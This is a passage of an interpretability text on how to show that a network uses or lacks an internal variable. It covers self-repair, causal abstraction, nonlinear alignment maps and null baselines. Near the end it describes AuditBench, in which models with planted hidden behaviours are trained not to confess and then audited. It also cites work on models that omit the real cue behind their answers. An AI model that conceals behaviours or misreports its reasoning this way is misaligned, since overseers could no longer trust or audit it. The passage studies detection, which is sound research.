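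Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is opposition that was there before anyone removed anything. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in these neurons by degrees, on a scale λ. At 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer separates true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. They found that a later part r typically contributes

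E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

to the verdict, where own_r and γ_r are fixed numbers. If γ_r is negative, the part's support for the verdict rises steadily as the signal weakens. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that they could test in this way fitted the formula, all with negative slopes.

The straight lines are good evidence that compensation can happen without a part suddenly switching on, but weaker evidence that all self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 parts for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsehood. The lines also describe averages, whereas much of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found was between individual tokens.

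A true spare can also produce a straight line. Suppose we rebuild STEPWISE with a unit P that holds V and a second unit B = V − P, which supplies whatever P leaves out. The next step uses P + B. In ordinary runs P equals V, so B is always 0 and no probe can read V from it. If we halve P's signal, B supplies the missing half, and if we remove P, B supplies all of V. The next step therefore still receives V if we remove either unit alone, but not if we remove both.

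A useless unit that is always 0 and feeds into the same sum would look exactly like B in ordinary runs. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a part's activation, its effect when removed alone and the output's sensitivity to it can always separate a dormant spare from an irrelevant part. Their test, conditional co-ablation, compares the effect of removing a part before and after the main part is removed. Removing B has no effect while the main part is present but causes the complete loss of V once it is gone, whereas removing the useless unit has no effect in either case.

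On GPT-2 small, this test ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from ordinary runs. Removing other sets of three heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%, which is below chance. The result therefore depends on which parts are removed. But the analyst has to know the main part already, so the test can't help someone who has found no trace of the mechanism.

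### Work divided over layers and positions

In the name task, the computation is divided among heads at different token positions, and no single head performs all of it. At the second "John", in "John gave a drink to", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. Other heads bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John". The name movers then copy the other name.

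Wang and colleagues used path patching to detect such an arrangement. This method replaces the signal that one part sends to another and leaves the other routes unchanged. They also patched the outputs of the heads at the second "John" with states from sentences where the recorded position was different. This reduced the lead by at least 88% as much as patching the heads that receive this information. Using different names at the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore pass on a position, so an analyst who searched their outputs for the name "John" would have looked for the wrong variable.

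When a mechanism is spread over several layers, a measurement at one layer can detect a quantity that does not persist in later layers. Patrawala and colleagues compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In every family except GPT-2 and Phi, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine between the two contributions averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. If the contributions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not show this tendency. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

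They suggest that layers produce candidate features and that the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. This could also help explain why descriptions of sparse autoencoder features often fit loosely, since some of those features may be candidates that the model is about to remove. That part is still conjecture, but the cancellation is reason enough to check whether V, once found at one layer, survives to the layer that is supposed to use it.

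### Arithmetic by many rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, they used numbers up to 1,000, each of which is a single token. They found a circuit that kept 96% of the model's performance, by their measure, when they replaced all activations outside it with averages. A linear probe could read the answer at the last position from layer 16 onwards. From that layer on, the MLPs produced the answer, and they needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, to do so.

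Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number is even. The researchers defined a set of rule types and matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type. They call this arrangement a "bag of heuristics".

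Three made-up rules show how the votes can add up. Suppose one rule adds a vote to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer, gets all three votes. Without the rule about the last digit, ten numbers tie for first place.

Researchers can test for votes by removing the neurons for one rule at a time and checking which inputs fail. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other prompts fell less on average. Each prompt depends on several rules, so removing one often leaves enough votes for the correct answer. Removing neurons from several matching rules reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought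 accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

The rules also help explain the model's mistakes. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer.

A model like this contains an addition mechanism if we mean an organised set of parts that produces correct sums over a stated range. Nikankin and colleagues deny that it has a robust algorithm, partly because it still makes mistakes within that range. But an algorithm can work by voting. In McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, groups of neurons also vote for sets of possible answers, and their votes single out the right one every time. This counts as an algorithm because one short description covers all the groups and explains why they never fail. Nobody has such a description for Llama's rules, so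 they are more like the local rules in the Othello network.

In addition as children learn it, the internal variable is the carry. In 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. Setting the carry to 0 would change the answer from 42 to 32. To find a carry in Llama, an analyst would need a single intervention that lowers the answer by 10 on every sum with a carry from the last column. The ablations by rule type, which are a different test, make it plausible that the model has no carry but don't rule one out. The researchers also warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

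### The argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon

Philosophers were arguing about spread-out networks long before language models. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small network with four hidden units to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", true or false. They trained a second network on the same statements and one more. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no part of the second corresponded to the extra statement. They argued roughly as follows:

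1. On the common-sense view, beliefs are functionally discrete, which means that one belief can cause an action while another, held at the same time, plays no part.
2. In a distributed network, the same units and weights store all the statements.
3. So whenever the network answers, everything it has stored is at work, and it makes no sense to say that one stored item caused the answer and another did not.
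4. So the network has no beliefs in the common-sense sense.
5. If people's minds are networks of this kind, people have no such beliefs either.

Their example for the first premise is Alice, who believes that she can send e-mail from her office and that she can talk to her research assistant there. Either belief could explain why she goes, but on a given day she may go only because of the first. They limited the argument to networks offered as models of thinking itself, and excluded models of how a brain carries out symbolic steps.

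Critics mostly attacked the step from 2 to 3. Andy Clark replied that items that share all their units can still be distinct under a higher-level description, such as one that groups a network's activation patterns. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel presented a counterexample, a network whose representations share the same parts but are not all causally active together. In their view, representations can be functionally discrete without being physically separate.

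The layer with three arrows shows why they are right. Suppose the next step outputs "yes" when the reading of A exceeds 0.25. With A and B both on, the state is (0.5, 0.87), the reading of A is 0.5 and the output is "yes". If we subtract b, the reading rises to 1 and the output stays the same. If we subtract a instead, the reading falls to −0.5 and the output becomes "no". So only A caused the output, although A and B were stored in the same two units.

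Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated a reply based on activations, and objected that an activation pattern lasts only while the network is answering, whereas a person keeps a belief for years. On their view, a lasting belief would have to be in the weights.

Weights can be functionally discrete, meaning that one stored answer can be removed without changing another, even when both answers depend on all the weights. For example, a unit with weights (3, 1) outputs 4 for the input (1, 1) and 2 for the input (1, −1), using both weights each time. Subtracting (2, 2) changes the weights to (1, −1). The outputs become 0 and 2, so changing both weights has removed only the first answer.

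This works cleanly because the two inputs are at right angles. If they overlapped, subtracting one stored answer would usually disturb the other. So premise 2 does not establish step 3, but step 3 could still be true of a particular network, including the one with 17 statements. One way to investigate this is parameter decomposition, which looks for pieces of the weights that can be separated in this sense.

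### Distributed or absent

The same reasoning applies to internal variables, whether or not we would call them beliefs. A variable needs no part of its own, but there has to be something we can do to the parts that amounts to changing the variable. V is distributed, as opposed to absent, if we can find a set of parts S and a fixed rule g_v for each value v such that

N[S ← g_v(S)](x) = A[V ← v](x) for every input x in the range

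One joint change to the parts of the network N sets V to v, and the output then follows the algorithm A on every input. The rule for this change may use the current state of the parts, but not the input itself or the right answer, because the rule would then be doing the computation instead of the network.

| Arrangement | Joint change that sets V | Does V pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Move the state along V's direction | Yes, unless too many other features interfere |
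| Spare parts | Set the main part and control every spare | Yes, if the parts really carry V |
| Divided work | Change V where one stage passes it to the next | Yes, if some stage passes V on |
| Votes | Change every rule that depends on V | Only if the rules' states keep V separate enough to set |

In SPREAD, raising both a and b by 1 changes V from 0 to 1 on every input that has V = 0. In the network with P and B, changing P alone fails because B restores the old value, but changing P while holding B at 0 succeeds. The failed swap on P alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the mechanism was absent. For the name task, the patching results suggest that the position of the repeated name would pass, though they measure an average fall in the lead, not a predicted answer on each input.

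A network that combines votes from many parts may or may not contain V. The parity network that counts ones always gives the right answer, but V fails this test there because, as in LIST, two inputs that should give different outputs once V is set leave the network in the same state. That network distributes the computation of parity over many parts, and V is absent.

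## How freely a mechanism may be matched to a network

The test for a distributed variable allows any fixed rule that uses only the state of the chosen parts. If those parts carry enough information to identify the input, a rule can identify it and then compute the right answer from it. A search that allows such rules will miss few mechanisms, but it will also report mechanisms that aren't there.

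### Putnam's rock

Philosophers met this problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. For example, an automaton might alternate between states A and B. A slowly warming rock is in a slightly different physical state each minute, say r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we label r1 and r3 "A" and r2 and r4 "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, like the automaton. With other labels, the rock would match any other automaton.

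David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels cover only what the rock happened to do. An automaton's rules also fix what it would have done from any other state, and the labels don't show that the rock would have done the same. But he found that requiring the object to follow the rules from every state was still too weak for simple automata. Suppose we attach a clock to the rock, and a dial with one position for each starting state. We can label every combination of time and dial position with the state the automaton would have reached, and the rock then follows the rules wherever we set the dial. Chalmers therefore also required that the automaton's states have several components, that each component correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the parts affect one another as the components do.

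Geiger and colleagues build on this reply, using causal abstraction to make "affect one another as the components do" precise.

### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Let N be a network and A an algorithm. We need one function, π, that turns states of N into values of A's variables, and another, ω, that turns interventions on N into interventions on A. Then A is a causal abstraction of N if π can produce every state of A and

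π(state of N after intervention i) = state of A after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that we allow. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the algorithm.

In the strictest version, each variable of A has its own group of units in N, and no two groups overlap. STEPWISE meets this standard, with one unit for V and one for x3. In most trained networks, variables share units, so researchers first describe each layer in new coordinates. An alignment map φ turns the layer's vector h into an equally long vector z. It must be reversible, which means that each h gives a different z and each z comes from some h. To swap V, we then:

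1. compute z = φ(h) for the base input and z′ = φ(h′) for the donor;
2. replace the coordinates of z that stand for V with those of z′;
3. convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the network run on.

In SPREAD, the map φ(a, b) = (a + b, a − b) gives V its own coordinate. This map is linear, like the maps distributed alignment search normally considers, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

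### What an unrestricted map can do

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if φ can be any reversible map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all possible texts can.
- Different inputs leave every layer in different states.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
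- The network has room for a unit for each variable, in a suitable order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ in two steps. The first step gives the states that occur in ordinary runs new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the whole state. The coordinate for V then identifies the input, and therefore the value of V.

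The second step deals with swaps. A swap between two different states joins the donor's coordinate for V to the base's other coordinates. No ordinary run produces that combination, so we can still choose which state φ⁻¹ sends it to. The combination identifies both inputs, so we can calculate the algorithm's output after the swap. We then make φ⁻¹ send the combination to an unused state from which the network gives that output. There are always enough unused states, because the combinations are countable and the suitable states are uncountable.

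Every swap then succeeds, but only because the map itself runs the algorithm and selects a state that leads to the right answer.

We can build such a map by hand for LIST WITH COPIES, which computes parity with four detectors and never computes V. Its three idle copies identify the input. The rule is:

- if the donor has the same V as the base, change nothing;
- if it has a different V, leave the copies alone and set the detectors as they would be for the base input with x1 flipped.

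Flipping x1 changes V but not x3, so the output is always what the stepwise algorithm predicts.

| Base | Donor | Donor's V | Predicted output | Change to the detectors | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 switches on | 1 |
| 101 | 000 | 0 | 1 | 001 switches on | 1 |
| 100 | 111 | 0 | 0 | 100 switches off | 0 |
| 110 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 010 switches on | 1 |

The rule is reversible, as an alignment map must be. For each setting of the copies, it uses two patterns of detectors, one for each value of V. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100% over all 64 input pairs. A similar rule that flips x3 also gives 100% IIA for a rival variable, x2 XOR x3, which the network doesn't compute either.

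The copies make this possible. Without them the network is LIST, where four of the eight inputs produce the same hidden state. LIST therefore breaks the second assumption, and no map can raise its IIA above 62.5%. This suggests testing a suspicious match by removing parts that the network doesn't need in ordinary runs and seeing whether the swaps still succeed. The test is harder to apply when the same units both identify the input and perform the computation.

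### Matches on random networks

The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't show that it can be found in practice, so the researchers tried to train some, using reversible neural networks as flexible alignment maps. They started with a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. When its weights were still random, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%. Once the network was trained, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. This difference between layers disappeared with nonlinear maps.

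They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map had a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

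The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, and these random models did not, so flexible maps can succeed even where the theorem doesn't apply. But no type of map matched the small network to an algorithm that copies the first object to an internal variable, and IIA stayed at around 50%. The researchers think their maps were not powerful enough.

The resulting problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if we allow any map, a perfect score is no evidence that the network uses the variable. We therefore have to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and nobody has a principled way to do so. The debate over how powerful to make a probe also ended without one.

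### Counting all the explanations

Even simple maps can allow several explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the possible explanations of a small XOR network. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of matching variables to groups of units that gave an IIA of 100%. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits that compute XOR on their own and then for logic gates that fit the circuits' units. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

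Increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers of interpretations and matches, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

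Méloux and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether the data can determine a single answer. Many of these explanations agree on which variables are present and only place the same algorithm in different units, as we would expect if the network has redundant parts. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there are few chances to tell two algorithms apart. But two different algorithms did pass, so a perfect score for V is not enough to show that the network uses V rather than some other variable.

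### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

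Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) give a similar demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, using BERT, an older language model. They randomized its weights and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A probe can therefore succeed even when the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

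They propose extending the random-weight baseline, which researchers already use for probes, to other methods and treating it as a null hypothesis. An analyst would accept a finding only if the trained network clearly does better than copies with random weights. For example, the chance of it outscoring all of 99 random copies by luck is 1 in 100. When they applied a test of this kind to probes, it removed some false findings and made other effects much smaller.

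This control would have revealed the problem with the nonlinear maps on Pythia, which also scored 100% on random models. But it tests only the method. If a map scores 100% on both the trained and the random models, we can't tell from its score whether V is present. Beating a random network is also a very weak test, as the researchers admit. A network trained to do the same task without V would be a more demanding comparison.

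### Which maps to allow

Allowing only linear maps removes the false match on LIST WITH COPIES. Its output is the sum of the detectors, so in a linear swap, replacing a donor that has V = 0 with one that has V = 1 changes the output by the same amount for every base input. The algorithm requires the output to rise when the base has x3 = 0 and to fall when it has x3 = 1, so no linear map can get every swap right.

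But the restriction to linear maps can also exclude a real mechanism. Suppose a network computes V, stores it with x3 in a single unit as h = 2V + x3, and outputs 1 whenever h is between 0.5 and 2.5. The base input has V = 0 and x3 = 1, so h = 1, and the donor input has V = 1 and x3 = 0, so h = 2. Swapping the donor's V into the base should make V and x3 both 1, so the output should be 0. A linear swap can only set h to a value from 1 to 2, where the output is always 1. A map that first separates h into V and x3 can change V alone, which sets h to 3 and gives the correct output, 0.

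It is unclear how often language models store variables like this. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model uses and stores nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* counts the circle that represents the days of the week as an example, but a linear map can isolate the plane containing the circle, so linear swaps can capture it. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that such variables are rare, because most searches use linear tools.

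We could allow nonlinear maps but prefer simpler ones. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training, while the random model needed a more complex map. A fall in the complexity required is some evidence that training has organised the model around the variable, but it doesn't tell us how complex a map to allow. Any limit will exclude variables whose encoding is too complex for the permitted maps, even if the network's later layers can decode them. We could allow maps as powerful as those layers, since the layers can't use a variable they can't recover. When many layers remain, though, that would allow very powerful maps.

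A map that works only on the inputs used to fit it may have memorised the answers. Maps trained for Pythia on one set of names had low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) when tested on another set. When the names were not separated in this way, the maps did generalise to new sentences, even on random models, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are.

Another weakness of this restriction is that a map can generalise by learning to do the task itself. The rule for LIST WITH COPIES is short and works on every input. Requiring maps to generalise also excludes real mechanisms with a narrow range. A model might compute V one way for common names and another way for rare ones, so a map fitted to the common names would fail on the rare ones.

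An analyst who tries 20 independent maps, each with a 5% chance of a false match, has a 64% chance of at least one. Choosing the map or the class of maps before the experiment avoids this. In the dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues recommend that analysts specify which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. But analysts then can't find a code they didn't think of. An analyst who had committed to linear maps for black and white discs, for example, would have missed the board in the Othello network.

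### Conditions for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, combine several of these restrictions. They define a "world model" as something we can read from a network's internal state that also describes the part of the world that produced the input. Both the function that reads it from the network and the function that derives it from the world must belong to classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. They add further conditions:

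- The model is *learned* if no function of the same simple type can read it directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output.
- It is *causal* if its value determines some aspect of the output.

Their main example is a network that a team at OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was positive or negative. When the team fixed this neuron's value, the network wrote positive or negative text depending on the value they chose.

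In STEPWISE, V alone does not meet the causal condition, because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever V is. The pair (V, x3) meets all the conditions. So a variable that works only in combination with others has to be tested with them.

On ordinary inputs, the same pair also passes in LIST WITH COPIES. A linear probe can read it from the hidden layer but not from the input, and its value always fits the output. To establish causality, Li and colleagues also suggest testing states that ordinary inputs don't produce. Such a test exposes the false match. If we set the copy of x3 to 0 on input 001, the probe reads both V and x3 as 0. That predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs 1.

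The conditions also exclude some variables that a network uses. A variable does not count as learned if we can read it linearly from the input, or as emergent if we can read it from the output, even if the network relies on it heavily. This is reasonable if the aim is to find evidence of interesting learning. For deciding whether a mechanism is present, it is better to treat failing either condition as a warning that the reading has another explanation. Li and colleagues also allow for *local* world models, which hold only for some inputs, and suspect that these are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

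### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but do not think it refutes their account. They hold that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps. They accept that if the class is unrestricted, almost every network implements every algorithm for its task. Each match gives us a way to control the network's output, which is all that implementation in this minimal sense guarantees. They deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

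They compare the theorem with a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Such results also put no limit on the mapping between the system and the model, so they only weakly support inferring a particular mechanism from good behaviour, though people often find them reassuring about what a successful system contains.

Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation usually has to predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike in that both match or both differ. If our explanation is that she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect her to succeed with arrows in place of faces. This prediction is reliable only if she processes new objects in the same way, so that the internal state representing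 "same" is also correct for them. A map that computes the right answer itself, outside the system being explained, gives us no reason to expect this. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would do on altered versions of a task.

The right restriction on maps probably differs between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Choosing it case by case is reasonable when explaining a success, but it complicates null results. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that transformers with random weights almost certainly give different inputs different states, if we ignore rounding. If trained transformers do too, and meet the paper's other assumptions, an unrestricted map can find any variable in them, so no claim of absence could be true. A report that a variable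 is absent therefore has to name the class of maps it covers and give a reason to think the network would have stored the variable in a form those maps can reach.

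## What counts as evidence of absence

An analyst who has searched for V and found nothing needs a further reason to say that V isn't there. Four kinds of evidence can provide one:

- **Lost information.** Inputs with different values of V leave the network in the same state everywhere V could act.
- **A rival mechanism.** The network does the task in another way, which accounts for its successes and its errors and leaves no work for V.
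- **A calibrated search.** The same method usually finds V in similar networks that are known to contain it.
- **Telltale failures.** On new inputs, the network makes mistakes that a network using V would not make.

### Lost information

This argument proves that V can't be recovered from the detectors in LIST, the parity network, because they are all off for both 000 and 101, although V differs between those inputs. The proof doesn't depend on how good the probe is.

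To show that a network lacks V, we have to look everywhere V could act. STEPWISE also gives the same output for 000 and 101, because its last step has already combined V with x3. An analyst who looked only at that output would wrongly conclude that STEPWISE lacks V. We also have to check connections that bypass a layer. If LIST had a direct connection from x1 and x2 to its output unit, identical detectors would not show that it lacks V.

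The proof also covers only the inputs that leave LIST in identical states. Each odd input leaves LIST in a unique state, so the proof rules out a mechanism that computes V for all eight inputs, but not one that computes it only for the odd inputs.

A low probe score cannot replace identical states as evidence, because it sets only a lower limit on how much information the states contain about V, and the argument requires an upper limit. We can find an upper limit for LIST by listing all eight states. Nobody can do this for a language model, whose states almost always differ at least slightly between prompts.

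Sometimes a model's design limits what a state can represent. In a transformer such as Llama, the state above a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. If "Cape" is a single token, the state above it is the same for *Cape Fear* as for any other title that begins with "Cape" and follows the same words. That state therefore cannot identify Scorsese, but the states above later tokens could.

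### A rival mechanism

Suppose an analyst finds a circuit that works like a table from film titles to years, and it gives the same answer as the full model for 900 of 1,000 films. The model could still be using the director for the other 100. How much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to recover therefore depends on the claim. Recovering 90% may be enough to show that the model doesn't usually need the director, but not that it never uses one. Barez and colleagues report that typical circuits recover 60% to 80%, which leaves even more cases where the model could be using the mechanism in question.

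An average can also hide a large gap. If a circuit produces 120% of the right answer's lead on half of the prompts and 72% on the other half, it recovers 96% on average, even though more than a quarter of the lead on the second half comes from outside the circuit. It is safer to compare the circuit with the network one input at a time, and to include the network's mistakes, because they can help distinguish between mechanisms. A table that stores the director's birth year for each film might be wrong for one Scorsese film and right for the rest, whereas a model that always identified the director first and had the wrong birth year for Scorsese would make the same mistake on all his films.

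Even full recovery does not exclude V. Suppose we join LIST and STEPWISE into one network that outputs the larger of their two answers. The detectors alone get every input right, and so does the half that computes V. Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. An analyst should therefore also remove the rival circuit and check that accuracy falls to the level of guessing. In the joined network, accuracy would stay at 100% after the detectors were removed. If accuracy does fall to the level of guessing, no complete alternative remains, but V might have shared parts with the circuit and been removed with it.

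Researchers rarely state what such claims depend on. In a position paper on causal claims in interpretability, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu list two assumptions behind activation patching: that the circuit includes every causal pathway, and that patching doesn't activate dormant ones. A claim that V is absent depends heavily on the first assumption.

Work on planetary orbits shows how much we can conclude from evidence for a rival mechanism. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict a planet's next position. One method, Newton's, is to compute the gravitational force on the planet and work out how it will move. Another, based on Kepler's finding that orbits are ellipses, is to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along the curve.

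When the models were given 100 past positions, linear probes explained 99.8% of the variation in the measurements of the ellipse but only about 90% of the variation in the force. When the models were given just two positions, the probes explained about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the force. Liu and colleagues conclude that long contexts lead to Kepler's method and short ones to Newton's.

This makes the ellipse a plausible alternative, but it doesn't show that the long-context models don't use force. In these simulations the sun's pull depended only on the planet's position, which the models received as input, so a probe might recover much of the force even if no model computed it. The researchers also read the activations without changing them. A stronger test would change the model's representation of the ellipse and check that the predicted path changes to match, then change its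 representation of the force and check that the path doesn't.

### A calibrated search

A failed search is stronger evidence of absence when the method is more sensitive, and researchers can estimate sensitivity by planting something and checking whether the method finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess to their behaviour, using a stronger method for half of each group.

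An AI agent investigated each model and made ten final guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and toolset.

| Search | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | all 56 | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best tool | all 56 | 58.0% |
| Average over all sets of tools | learned from documents, weaker training against confession | 51.3% |
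| Average over all sets of tools | learned from conversations, stronger training against confession | 22.2% |

The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to complete. For the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Success also varied with the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17.

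Tools that read internal states did worse than the best tools that only prompted the model. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though in one model autoencoders raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. In another case, the autoencoder found features related to programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent didn't follow up on them. A search can therefore fail even when the tool has detected the right signal.

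These rates carry over to another model only if its hidden behaviour would be about as hard to find as the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviours that develop more diffusely. They also used 12 of the models to develop the tools, which may make the rates slightly too high. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the rates do not measure false alarms.

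### Telltale failures

A network may answer correctly on familiar inputs without having the mechanism. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that always gives each column the same probability has no information about the board, but if each column can hold 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

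They therefore tested whether models respond correctly over longer sequences. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The internal variable is the current intersection. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model that relies on this variable should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different intersections, it should allow different continuations.

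| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Linear probe reads the intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same place, same continuations (score) | 10% | 50% |
| Different places, correct differences found (score) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid route without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid route when 1% of turns are random detours | 69% | 99% |
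| Valid route when 10% of turns are random detours | 8% | 100% |

The probe found the intersection in most cases for both models, but the model trained on shortest routes often failed after a detour. The random-walk model handled detours well, although it too often treated two routes to the same place differently. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers reconstructed one street map from the model's routes and another from correct routes with errors added at the same rate. The map from the correct routes with added errors was much closer to the real one, while the map from the model's routes included streets running in impossible directions.

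These failures count against V only if we assume that a network with V would have avoided them. A model could represent its current location and still fail after a detour, because the step that plans the rest of the route was trained only on shortest routes. So the failures are good evidence that the model doesn't rely on a coherent map in general, but weaker evidence that it doesn't represent its current location.

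Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer whose predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in planetary positions. They then trained it further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of these formulas ignored distance altogether. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

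Liu and colleagues found that the input format partly caused the transformer's failure on force. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and training had not arranged these tokens accurately in space. A linear probe on the token vectors explained only 86% of the variation in position, and a model without accurate distances can't compute an accurate force. But their long-context models, which received continuous coordinates, still favoured ellipses. The failure is therefore evidence of how such models work, but it isn't a limit on what transformers can learn.

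Testing a network by training it further also changes its weights, so the test measures what the network readily learns. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on Othello games and then on small new tasks that depended on the board. On scales where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A transformer that had not been trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet the earlier probes and interventions had found a representation of the board in a similar network and shown that its moves depended on it. A network can use such a representation to choose legal moves without using it for anything else. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the board, its wrong boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the right ones.

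### The rule "not established"

The rule that a failed test supports only "not established" comes from *What Would Falsify It?*, where Arshia Eftekharizadeh applied it to models' explanations of their own answers. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, adding this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations gave the expert's opinion as the reason. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the models used this cue in producing the explanation, even if they didn't mention it.

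In one model, a direction in the internal state recovered the cue accurately, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction of similar geometry. But the result failed its control, because directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh does not conclude that the explanation ignores the cue, because another direction, a nonlinear code or an untested component could carry it.

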